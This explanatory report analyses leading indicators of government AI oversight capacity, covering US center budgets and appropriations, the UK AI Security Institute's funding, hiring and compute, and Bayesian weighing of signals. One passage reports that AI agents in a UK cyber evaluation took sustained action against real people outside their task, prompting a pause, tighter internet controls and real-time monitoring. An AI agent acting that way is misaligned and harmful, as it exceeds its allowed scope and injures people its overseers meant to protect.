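# Leading indicators for forecasting government AI oversight capacity

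## What oversight capacity is and what makes a signal useful

Government oversight of advanced AI means finding out what the most capable AI systems can do and acting on the findings. Governments began to set up bodies for this work in 2023. An AI company can release a new model every few months, but a government may need years to approve funding, hire engineers and pass a law. People who have to plan around oversight, such as legislators, company lawyers and researchers estimating the risk of an accident, would like to know how much of it there will be in two years. They can't observe that directly, so they have to decide how much evidence a budget request, a job advertisement, a deadline in a statute or a new director provides.

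Three bodies supply most of that evidence.

**The US center** tests AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under agreements that developers enter voluntarily. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Joe Biden established it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

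**The UK institute** is the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before public release.

**The EU AI Office** is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

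Only the EU AI Office can fine a company. Whether that makes it the strongest of the three depends on what else oversight needs.

### The six parts

Oversight capacity is a government's actual ability to find out what advanced AI systems can do and to act on what it finds. It has six parts:

- **People:** engineers, scientists and lawyers who are at their desks, as opposed to boxes on an organisation chart.
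- **Money:** funds that the body can spend this year and can count on for the next.
- **Technical means:** computing power (compute), test software and a secure place to run dangerous tests.
- **Access:** the models themselves, early enough and in enough depth to test them properly.
- **Legal power:** the right to demand information, to delay or forbid a release, or to fine.
- **Freedom to report and act:** room to publish unwelcome findings, and to use the powers above, without asking a political superior each time.

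Suppose an agency has 60 engineers, $50 million a year, its own computing cluster, a statute that lets it forbid the release of a dangerous model, and a director whom no minister can overrule. It lacks only early access, because companies hand over each model on the day they release it. A thorough test takes six weeks, so if a model can break into hospital networks, the agency learns this six weeks after the public gets the model, when it is too late to forbid the release. A scorecard that added up the parts would give this agency five out of six, even though it has almost no ability to stop a dangerous release.

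Capacity is therefore more like the product of its parts than their sum, though this comparison is slightly overstated because some parts have substitutes. A company may fix a flaw because a tester pointed it out, even if no law requires it to. And anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and test it without the company's permission.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring and rethought the design of the tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. The work stopped because the institute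 lacked a secure place to do it, which more staff, money or access would not have fixed.

Political scientists have debated the same problem for government as a whole. In *What Is Governance?*, Francis Fukuyama (2013) defined governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services". He proposed judging a bureaucracy by its capacity, meaning its resources and the professionalism of its staff, and its autonomy, meaning how much freedom its political superiors leave it. Autonomy shrinks as those superiors issue more instructions and more detailed ones. In his account, quality follows an inverted U as autonomy increases, because a micromanaged agency cannot use its judgment and an agency that sets its own goals has escaped political control. The best level of autonomy rises with capacity, so an agency full of well-trained professionals should have considerable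 freedom, while one full of incompetent political appointees should be bound by rules.

Oversight capacity is broader than what Fukuyama calls capacity. It includes people, money and technical means, which roughly match his first scale, and freedom to report and act, which roughly matches his second. He also warned that an agency with several superiors of equal standing can receive contradictory orders. The US center may be heading for this problem. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing the news website The Information, that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center, and that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to those two.

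Access has no close counterpart in Fukuyama's scheme, which covers what happens inside the state. According to Washington Monthly's *fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), scholars who replied to him commonly complained that he concentrated on governments and ignored governance by private actors. The complaint is a strong one for AI because private companies own the models that a government wants to examine.

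### Inputs and outputs

An oversight body's inputs are its funds, staff, machines and formal powers, and its outputs are what it does with them, such as testing models, using findings and issuing orders. Most published measures of AI governance focus more on inputs, and often on promised inputs. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), for example, scores national policies partly on the resources and expertise of the oversight body. A policy scores badly if it acknowledges a need for resources but commits none, and well if it specifies dedicated funding and requires technical, ethical and legal expertise. This is a sensible way to grade a document, but a government could earn the top score on the day of publication, before hiring anyone.

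*Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on countries' control over their own AI systems, makes a more useful distinction. It separates evidence of resources and formal arrangements from evidence of documented operation, and both from traced outcomes, which link a piece of evidence to a decision and its implementation. Its US evidence is strongest on resources, dependence on technology platforms and formal governance activity, so even a deliberate search finds more about what institutions have than about what resulted from it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed the readiness of governments, companies and other actors in six dimensions. It found that the weaker ones included technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability, which are the dimensions most closely related to finding out what is happening and acting on it.

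Fukuyama rejected output measures altogether, mainly because results depend on much besides the government. For example, the Coleman Report, a study of American schools in the 1960s, found that pupils' friends and families mattered far more to their results than public spending on education. Holt and Manning (2014), in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*, contrast this position with that of Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who would judge a government by what it achieves.

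For AI oversight, the objection rules out judging capacity by distant results, because a year without an AI disaster may reflect good supervision, cautious companies or luck. The objection is much weaker for things the oversight body itself does, such as completing a test or issuing an order. Fukuyama suggested treating output as something that state quality helps explain, which is close to the forecaster's task of predicting outputs from signals and inputs.

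Outsiders can see some of these outputs. They can count the US center's published assessments, and NIST lists several, including those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so outsiders can learn something from the count about the center's people and technical means, but very little about its access to unreleased American models. The UK institute publishes test results and, as in August 2026, accounts of its own failures. The EU AI Office's formal steps, such as fines, should leave a record. How findings are used is much harder to observe. The UK institute says its access lets it support companies' safety-related decisions, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a finding changed a decision.

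A lack of outputs is also ambiguous. Fukuyama notes that the United States showed in the two World Wars that it could collect far more tax than it does in peacetime, so its ordinary tax rate reflects a choice as well as an ability. Similarly, a regulator that has issued no fines may be unable to build a case, may prefer persuasion, or may have found nothing to punish. Telling these apart requires looking at its staff and its access.

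He also recommended measuring agency by agency, because a national average hides what Brazilians call "islands of excellence". Katherine Bersch, Sérgio Praça and Matthew Taylor did this for more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. Nobody has comparable data on AI regulators, but there are so few that a forecaster can look at each one.

### How to judge a leading indicator

A leading indicator is an observable sign that changes before the thing being forecast does. Building permits are one example, because builders apply for them months before anyone can move in. Three measurements show how good such an indicator is.

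*Lead time* is the interval between a signal and the date when the capacity it points to exists. That date may be long after the next encouraging announcement.

*Conversion rate* is the share of what a government announced that was in place by a stated date. If an agency advertises 100 posts in January and 45 of the new hires are at work in December, the conversion rate is 45% at one year. The figure means little without the date, because the same agency might reach 90% a year later, after the models it was meant to test have gone out of use.

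*False signals* are signs of capacity that never arrives or of a loss that does not happen. The center's changes of name illustrate the second kind. The center kept testing models after its name lost the word "safety" in June 2025, though an observer could reasonably have expected the testing to stop. It assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 after its release that June. The third name was even less informative. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that agencies were to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. The six tasks that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists for the renamed center match, almost word for word, the six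 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the previous name, and the main change is that "SI" replaces "AI".

To turn a signal into a forecast one needs Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if capacity will follow, divided by the probability of seeing it if capacity will not follow.

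In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new agency will be testing models before release within two years. The government then asks the legislature to fund the agency. If governments make such requests in 80% of the cases where capacity follows and in 40% of the cases where it does not, the likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2. The odds become 2 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. The request is useful evidence, but the agency is still unlikely to be testing models within the two years.

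If the budget contains no request, the ratio is 20/60, or one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 12 and the probability to about 8%. When nearly every serious government sends a signal, its absence is strong evidence against oversight capacity, while its presence is only weak evidence for it.

The example also shows why it matters how hard a signal is to send. If requests became so easy to make that governments also made them in 80% of the failing cases, the ratio would fall to 1 and a request would carry no information. There are too few AI oversight bodies to estimate these ratios from frequencies, so any number is a judgment. It is also a mistake to multiply the ratios of two signals when one largely repeats the other, as a press release about a budget request does.

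### Six signals and who controls them

| Signal | Who controls it | How cheaply a government can produce it without meaning to build capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | The executive requests; the legislature provides | A request is very cheap. Enacted funding is costly, since the money has other claimants. |
| Hiring | The body itself, within pay and personnel rules that others set; candidates can refuse | An advertisement is cheap. People in post cost salaries every month. |
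| Mandates and deadlines | The legislature, or the executive by order | Cheap when no money or penalty comes with the duty. A binding power over companies costs a political fight. |
| Compute | Science and finance ministries, and suppliers | A pledge is cheap. Installed machines are expensive, though other users may get them. |
| Access agreements | Companies and the government jointly | Cheap for both sides when the agreement is voluntary. Repeated tests of unreleased models are harder to fake. |
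| Leaders | A minister or head of government | Very cheap: one appointment and one salary. |

Nearly every signal of oversight capacity has an early form that takes a government little effort and a later form that takes more. An agency requests funding before the legislature appropriates it, and advertises a job before hiring someone. A forecaster who waits for the later form gets a more reliable signal but less lead time. How much weight each signal deserves has to be judged from the record of particular cases.

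Control matters as much as cost, because a government that wants early access to models has to get it from companies, and where the law does not compel them, the terms depend on what they will accept. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that President Trump's June 2026 order encourages developers to grant 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. A legislature can grant legal power without any company's consent, but that power can still go unused. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that enforcement of the EU's AI Act ultimately depends on the capacity of the authorities that carry it out, and notes that governments have to compete for AI specialists in one of the most competitive labour markets.

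Signals of loss need separate treatment because capacity is quicker and easier to destroy than to build. An agency may spend a year recruiting 50 engineers who can all resign within a month. A minister can dismiss a director in an afternoon. An instruction to clear every publication with a political office would take away the agency's freedom to report without changing its budget, headcount or computers.

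## US budget requests and appropriations for AI model testing, 2023–2026

A president's budget request is often the first public figure for what the US center might have to spend, and it appears many months before the center could use the money to pay anyone. The fiscal 2026 request proposed a deep cut to the center's parent agency, which Congress rejected. The fiscal 2027 request implied a center more than twice as large, but the center had not reached that size by early December 2026.

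### From request to money spent

The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. The center's annual appropriation comes through NIST, and NIST's diagram of its budget process runs from the president's request to the arrival of funds. With spending added at the end, there are five steps:

1. NIST proposes a budget to the Commerce Department, which submits its own to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. The president then sends Congress a request for the whole government.
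2. Appropriations committees in the House and the Senate each write a bill.
3. The two chambers agree on one text and the president signs it. An explanatory statement tells agencies how to divide the large sums in the law.
4. NIST drafts a spending plan, which Commerce and OMB review and Congress approves.
5. NIST obligates the money, which means committing it to salaries, contracts and equipment.

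A budget request can be out of date before Congress acts on it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the administration prepared its fiscal 2027 request for the center before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models that were markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks autonomously.

Congress also often misses the October deadline. It then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies at their existing funding levels, so any requested increase has to wait.

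Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* records that, in the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and, within that, "up to $10,000,000" to the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the center less without violating the instruction.

Once an appropriations law is in force, the executive can still slow or redirect money. Congress tried to limit this in fiscal 2026 by requiring spending plans within 45 days and barring agencies from moving funds out of listed programmes without the committees' approval. In November 2026, the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation warned in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the protective language for fiscal 2027 was unsettled and that research agencies remained exposed to delay and redirection. Discretion can also help the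 center, because IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account is flexible, and NIST's leaders could move some of it to model testing.

In fiscal 2025, Congress gave NIST's whole AI programme, which includes the center, $51.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that the programme obligated $38.2 million of this (75%) that year. It had 81 posts, but its staff worked the equivalent of only 67 full-time jobs. Most of the unobligated money seems to have been carried into fiscal 2026, when NIST planned to obligate $70.0 million, $14.0 million more than that year's new appropriation of $56.0 million.

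### The center's money, year by year

Few committee figures cover the center itself, so the table gives NIST-wide figures where nothing closer is available.

| Fiscal year | Requested | House and Senate bills | Enacted for the center | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None in the regular budget; the center did not yet exist | – | $10 million | – |
| 2025 | No confirmed figure for the center | No regular bill became law | $10 million, in a year funded by stopgap | $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026 |
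| 2026 | No confirmed figure for the center; NIST: $831.9 million | NIST: House $1.28 billion, Senate $1.6 billion | Up to $10 million | Rest of the loan |
| 2027 | $27 million ($28 million on another count) | NIST: House $1.30 billion, Senate $1.1 billion | None yet; still $10 million a year | – |

The center's enacted funding was $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, a new president took office, the center's name and priorities changed, and the models it was supposed to test became far more capable.

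Joe Biden's last budget request, for fiscal 2025, had little chance to affect the center's funding. Congress never passed a regular appropriation for that year and relied on stopgap funding throughout, so the center got the same $10 million as the year before.

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for government agencies' technology projects. It is easy to overlook because it was not part of the annual appropriation. IFP counts half of it in fiscal 2026 and so estimates the center's budget that year at about $15 million. IFP adds that the loan was meant for testing models for dangerous uses and developing good practice for federal agencies that adopt AI, a narrower purpose than the center's present mission.

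NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and no such transfer in fiscal 2026. If that transfer was the loan, the center had received less than half of the $10 million. If IFP is right that the loan was split evenly over two years, the center now has about a third less to spend than in fiscal 2026, because the loan has ended and the appropriation has not grown.

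### The cut that Congress refused

In 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress for $831.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2026, 28% less than the $1,156.9 million NIST had at the time. The largest single cut proposed was the elimination of a $175 million programme that supports manufacturers (NIST, 2025). The request for NIST's laboratories, whose budget line includes the center, was $707.2 million, down $150 million. A forecaster who took these figures at face value would have expected the center to compete for money within a shrinking agency in 2026.

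Congress provided NIST with $1,847.1 million, or 222% of the request. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists $663.2 million of this as earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects, often in their own districts. Without the earmarks, NIST received $1,183.9 million, or 142% of the request and 2% more than the year before. Congress cut funding for the laboratories by $13.25 million, about 9% of the cut that the administration had proposed.

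The committee stage was also a mixed guide. In July 2025 a House subcommittee approved $1.28 billion for NIST, and MeriTalk reported that the subcommittee had decided to "toss aside" the proposed cuts. But the $980 million for NIST's research account included nearly $273 million in earmarks for community projects. That left about $707 million for the laboratories, the amount the administration had requested. The subcommittee had saved the manufacturing programme but accepted the full laboratory cut.

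The Senate committee was more generous, approving $1.6 billion for NIST by 19 votes to 10 (Friedman, 2025, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*). The final law gave the laboratories $843.9 million, much closer to their old budget than to the House figure.

Federal Budget IQ had forecast that Congress would drastically scale back the administration's cuts to domestic programmes, especially the elimination of programmes that both parties supported. The package that included NIST's money passed the House by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15 in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. The request was poor evidence of NIST's budget because it showed what the White House wanted, not how many members of Congress wanted something else.

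The administration tried again for fiscal 2027 with a request of $854.0 million, also 28% below the current level without earmarks, and the House responded in the same way. Its bill would provide $1,299.8 million, according to Gates and Szakal's June 2026 update. The laboratories would receive $725.4 million of that, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested for them. The NIST total is therefore a poor indicator of funding for AI testing.

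### The increase that has not arrived

The fiscal 2027 request proposed increasing the center's budget from $11 million, by NIST's count, to $27 million. AI was the only NIST programme it proposed to expand, while it proposed cutting quantum science by 32% and biotechnology by 35%.

NIST's June slides put the center's total at $28 million rather than $27 million. Both figures come from the same request, for $73.0 million across all of NIST's AI work. Congress had appropriated $56.0 million for that work in fiscal 2026, so the increase was $17.0 million, and adding that to the center's $11 million gives $28 million. The formal budget submission first raises the $56.0 million to $56.9 million to cover inflation, which makes the increase $16.1 million and the center's total $27 million. The $27 million figure is better because the inflation money was for the whole AI program, not only the center.

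The submission is unusually specific about what the increase would buy:

- $11 million for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, covering their abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security.
- $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models.
- 34 new posts, including evaluation scientists, research engineers and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations.
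- Eight published test reports in 2027 instead of four, rising to 12 instead of five by 2029–2031.

NIST assumed the new posts would be vacant for a quarter of the first year, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. The target for published reports already looks doubtful because the center had stopped publishing its findings by August 2026.

ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts* reported that the House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28, along party lines. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate sum for the center.

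In the meantime, a stopgap has kept the government open and runs until 11 December 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. Neither chamber had finished the annual spending bills as of 30 November, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate committee, expected another stopgap until February or March, and the administration had reportedly suggested 31 March.

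In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. That is a conversion rate of 37% on the $27 million request. But the center already had the $10 million, so the requested $16 million increase is more useful to a forecaster, and none of it had arrived. Congress hasn't refused the increase, and the rate could still rise.

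Even if Congress approves everything the administration requested in April 2026, extra testers would probably start work more than a year after the request. If Congress passes the full-year law at the end of March 2027, the spending plan could be due in mid-May under a 45-day rule like the one for fiscal 2026. NIST could spend the new money on recruitment only after the reviews, so the testers would probably start in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, close to the end of the fiscal year the request was meant to cover.

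### What the work would cost

A forecaster also needs to know whether $10 million or $27 million is enough for the center to do its work. IFP estimated the cost of the tasks the administration had given the center, mostly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations, compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies, and priced two versions of the center.

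A limited center would cost $26 million a year. It could run core tests on new American and foreign models for cyber, biological and similar dangers, set basic standards, and do some research on foreign use of AI. An equipped center would cost $84 million and could do everything in the plan. It would test more models more often, help intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects, and help set up a network for critical infrastructure operators to report AI-enabled attacks.

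The equipped version starts with four groups of technical and policy staff:

| Task | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which gives about $350,000 per person. At that rate, the $52 million in the table pays for roughly 150 people. IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and 10% for overhead. To the resulting base, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute.

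Salaries affect the total most because every cost in the estimate scales with payroll. If the center had to pay 10% more to attract people from AI companies, the total would rise by about $8 million. Compute accounts for less than $6 million of the $84 million. Tying compute to payroll is the least convincing assumption, since the cost of running an AI agent for several days depends on the AI model and the test, not on what the testers earn. A more realistic compute figure might be several times higher.

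The administration's $27 million almost matches the cost of the limited center, but NIST would spend it differently. Its 34 new posts would have an average salary of about $146,000, a quarter less than IFP assumes. Pay and benefits would take up only about a third of the increase, with most of the rest going to contracts, services and equipment. If IFP is right about what experienced testers cost, NIST may struggle to fill the posts at these salaries even with the money.

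Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gave an estimate close to IFP's larger figure. At a hearing in July 2026 he told Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources and said it was hard to recruit people who could earn much more in industry. Obernolte had admitted the month before that nobody could yet know the exact amount, so his figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

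IFP also advocates for more funding, and signed an April 2026 letter urging House appropriators to raise NIST's AI budget, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). Even so, IFP's estimate would have to be far too high for the center's present budget to look adequate. The center's $10 million would cover 38% of the estimated cost of the limited version and 12% of the equipped one.

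### Why the authorization bill is not money

Obernolte also sponsors H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the center a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That totals $120 million, which a reader could easily mistake for a doubling of the center's budget.

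An authorization permits an agency to run a programme and suggests how much Congress might spend on it. The agency can't spend anything without an appropriation, which different committees write in a separate bill. H.R. 9363 would therefore give the center no money, even if it became law.

The center has received $10 million a year since fiscal 2024 even though the bill has not become law, which shows that funding is only loosely tied to authorization. The $20 million that the center's supporters in Congress sought is also less than the $27 million that the administration has requested.

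Obernolte called the figure "insufficient." He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but didn't want it to endanger the bill's progress. The unanimous vote suggests that neither party wants to abolish the center, but it is weaker evidence about how large the center will be.

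### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. The fiscal 2026 law gave it what ARI called a "major increase". The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in November, would give the bureau $414,189,000, about 41 times the center's yearly allocation.

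The bureau's funding fits part of the pattern. Congress can raise spending on AI-related enforcement as well as on standards, and the Senate's new figure, like NIST's, will have no effect until it becomes law. But ARI's description doesn't compare the increase with the administration's request, so we can't tell from it whether Congress exceeded the request, as it did for NIST, or fell short of it.

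The clearest difference is that Congress commits money more firmly to the bureau than to the center. The bill gives the bureau its own heading and an exact amount, of which $94 million would remain available until spent. For fiscal 2026, an explanatory statement set only a maximum for the center, as part of a sum for AI within NIST's research account. A forecaster can follow the bureau's money from bill to law by checking one line, but has to wait for NIST's spending plan and accounts to learn how much of its maximum the center received.

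## The UK AI Security Institute: early money, fast hiring and computing power

In 2023, the British government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI. By August 2025 the taskforce had grown into an institute with about 250 staff, and by the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models. Forecasts based on the early signals would have been right about the institute's staff and funding, wrong about its legal powers, and possibly wrong twice about its supercomputers.

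### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace had surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and it took over from the taskforce. It started with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported.

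A funding announcement is stronger evidence that the money will be provided in Britain than in the United States, because a prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can normally count on Parliament to approve the government's spending. Sunak's announcement of £100 million was therefore closer to an American appropriation than to a president's budget request.

| Date | Funding | All staff | Technical staff |
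|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start | – | – |
| August 2025 | – | About 250 | About 90 |
| 2025–26, under interim director Adam Beaumont | £66 million a year | – | More than 100 |
| July 2026 | £240 million for the four years from April 2026 | – | More than 100 |
| October 2026 | A further £120 million | – | More than 100 |

The £240 million comes from the 2025–26 annual report and accounts of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026). It averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million the institute had been reporting. So until October 2026, the institute was facing four years of flat or falling funding.

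HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute. If the institute receives it over the same four years, its average budget will rise to £90 million a year. The money was part of a package for AI safety and British technology firms. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the total at more than £700 million, so the institute's share was about a sixth. Much of the rest went to other new bodies, such as a biosecurity laboratory and a centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

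These sums are easy to count twice. In May 2026, five months before the increase, The New York Times put the government's backing for the institute at £360 million. That equals £240 million plus £120 million, but the match may be a coincidence, because the newspaper's figure could include money spent since 2023. Until accounts show what the institute spent each year, a forecaster shouldn't add the three figures.

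The New York Times figure of "roughly 100 employees" almost certainly counts only technical staff, so it is not evidence of a fall from 250. Technical hiring does seem to have slowed, however. The institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, and in October 2026 the AI minister spoke of "over a hundred". The real number could be well above 100, but nothing in the published figures suggests another period of rapid growth.

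The UK institute's budget can be used to check the Institute for Progress's estimate of what the US center should cost. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, the institute's £66 million is about $88 million, close to the $84 million that the think tank proposed for a fully equipped center. With 250 staff, the UK budget comes to £264,000 per person, or about $350,000, which matches the think tank's figure. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the think tank looked at staffing in similar bodies, and the British budget also covers grants and equipment. Even so, the match suggests that the American estimate is realistic.

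### How the institute hired

Money alone doesn't explain the institute's fast hiring, since the EU AI Office also had money but struggled to fill its posts. The institute had four advantages.

András Baneth, a specialist in EU staffing, told Transformer that the AI Security Institute could pay more than typical civil service posts. In one advert, the institute places a technical researcher job outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff because of the expertise required. Pay below the senior leaders goes up to £145,000, or about $195,000. This is almost exactly the salary that the Institute for Progress assumed for the US center, and a third more than the average NIST has budgeted for its new posts there.

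This pay is still far below what AI companies offer. The New York Times found that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". The higher pay scale probably works by making that sacrifice bearable. Someone with a family in London may accept £145,000 instead of millions but refuse £70,000.

**Nationality.** For technical roles, where candidates are scarcest, the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Its policy and operations staff must meet the ordinary civil service rules, which favour British, Commonwealth and settled EU citizens. Xander Davies, the American head of the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. EU institutions, by contrast, must hire EU citizens.

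British law requires the civil service to recruit on merit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, allows time-limited exceptions, and its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI specialists as an example of people the government struggles to recruit. The institute approached the commission in 2024 about hiring some of the most sought-after people in the field, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). These exceptions speed up hiring, but people appointed for a limited time may later have to leave or compete for their jobs. Many contracts expiring at once would be an early sign of lost capacity.

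**Leaders.** Four people gave the institute credibility with the specialists it wanted:

- Ian Hogarth, its chair, is a technology investor who had backed Anthropic early.
- Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI.
- Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team.
- Adam Beaumont, interim director in 2025 and 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

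Hogarth told Transformer that the institute's founders designed it to escape much of the government's bureaucracy, as "great startups within government" do. He has an interest in presenting it that way, but the pay, visa and recruitment rules are documented, and each removed a specific obstacle that had kept other public bodies from hiring the same people.

The leadership has since changed. Henry de Zoete was director by early September 2026. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of that month for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The additional £120 million followed a month later, so these two changes within months were not part of a government retreat from the institute, though they could be a sign of trouble. Only later headcounts can show whether technical staff will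 follow Leung out.

### What an outsider could have seen in 2023

The £100 million and Sunak's personal interest were both publicly known. He had met the heads of the three companies and organised an international summit on the subject. His backing mattered because the institute needed exemptions from other parts of government, and these are easier to get with a prime minister's support.

Hogarth's appointment in June 2023 was also public. An appointment is easy to make and so usually a weak signal, but this one was stronger because Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026. His willingness to sell suggests that he probably expected the job to be more than ceremonial, but it was not evidence that the civil service would let him hire.

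Pay and nationality rules were probably the most useful and least noticed of the early signals. They appear in job adverts, so outsiders could see them as soon as recruitment began. A forecaster comparing two new agencies with equal budgets should have given better odds to the one that could hire foreigners and pay them £145,000.

Some causes of the institute's success could not be seen in 2023. The institute didn't approach the recruitment regulator until 2024, and the regulator didn't describe the arrangement publicly until January 2026. Irving and Beaumont had not yet joined. A fair forecaster in late 2023 would therefore have considered a working institute likely but not certain.

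The institute went on growing under Keir Starmer and kept its funding when Andy Burnham replaced him in July 2026, despite three events that had seemed to signal decline. Sunak lost the general election of July 2024 to the Labour Party, which had no particular reason to protect his project. The new government then cancelled a supercomputer that the institute had expected to use, and in February 2025 it removed "safety" from the institute's name.

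Keeping the institute may have been easier than creating it. By 2024 it had staff, equipment and agreements with companies, and its tests gave ministers information they couldn't get elsewhere. Closing it would have saved only a tiny share of the national budget.

### Computing power: announced, built, reserved and used

Compute is harder to interpret than money or staff because the word can refer to four different quantities: the capacity announced, the capacity built, any hours reserved for government evaluators, and the hours those evaluators use. Test results depend on the hours used, but most public figures describe the capacity announced.

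Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, went from announcement to full operation in about 22 months without much trouble. The government named Bristol as the site in September 2023 and launched the full machine in July 2025. Its 5,448 specialised AI chips could supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if they ran continuously.

The institute shares the machine with universities and other researchers, which is why a supercomputer's size is poor evidence of how much testing a government can do on it. In a hypothetical case where the operator reserved 5% of the hours for model testing and evaluators used 60% of those, they would have used about 1.4 million chip-hours, or 3% of the machine's total.

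Reserved computing hours can go unused for reasons unrelated to hardware. When the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026, for example, any computer time set aside for them would have gone unused until it could safely resume them.

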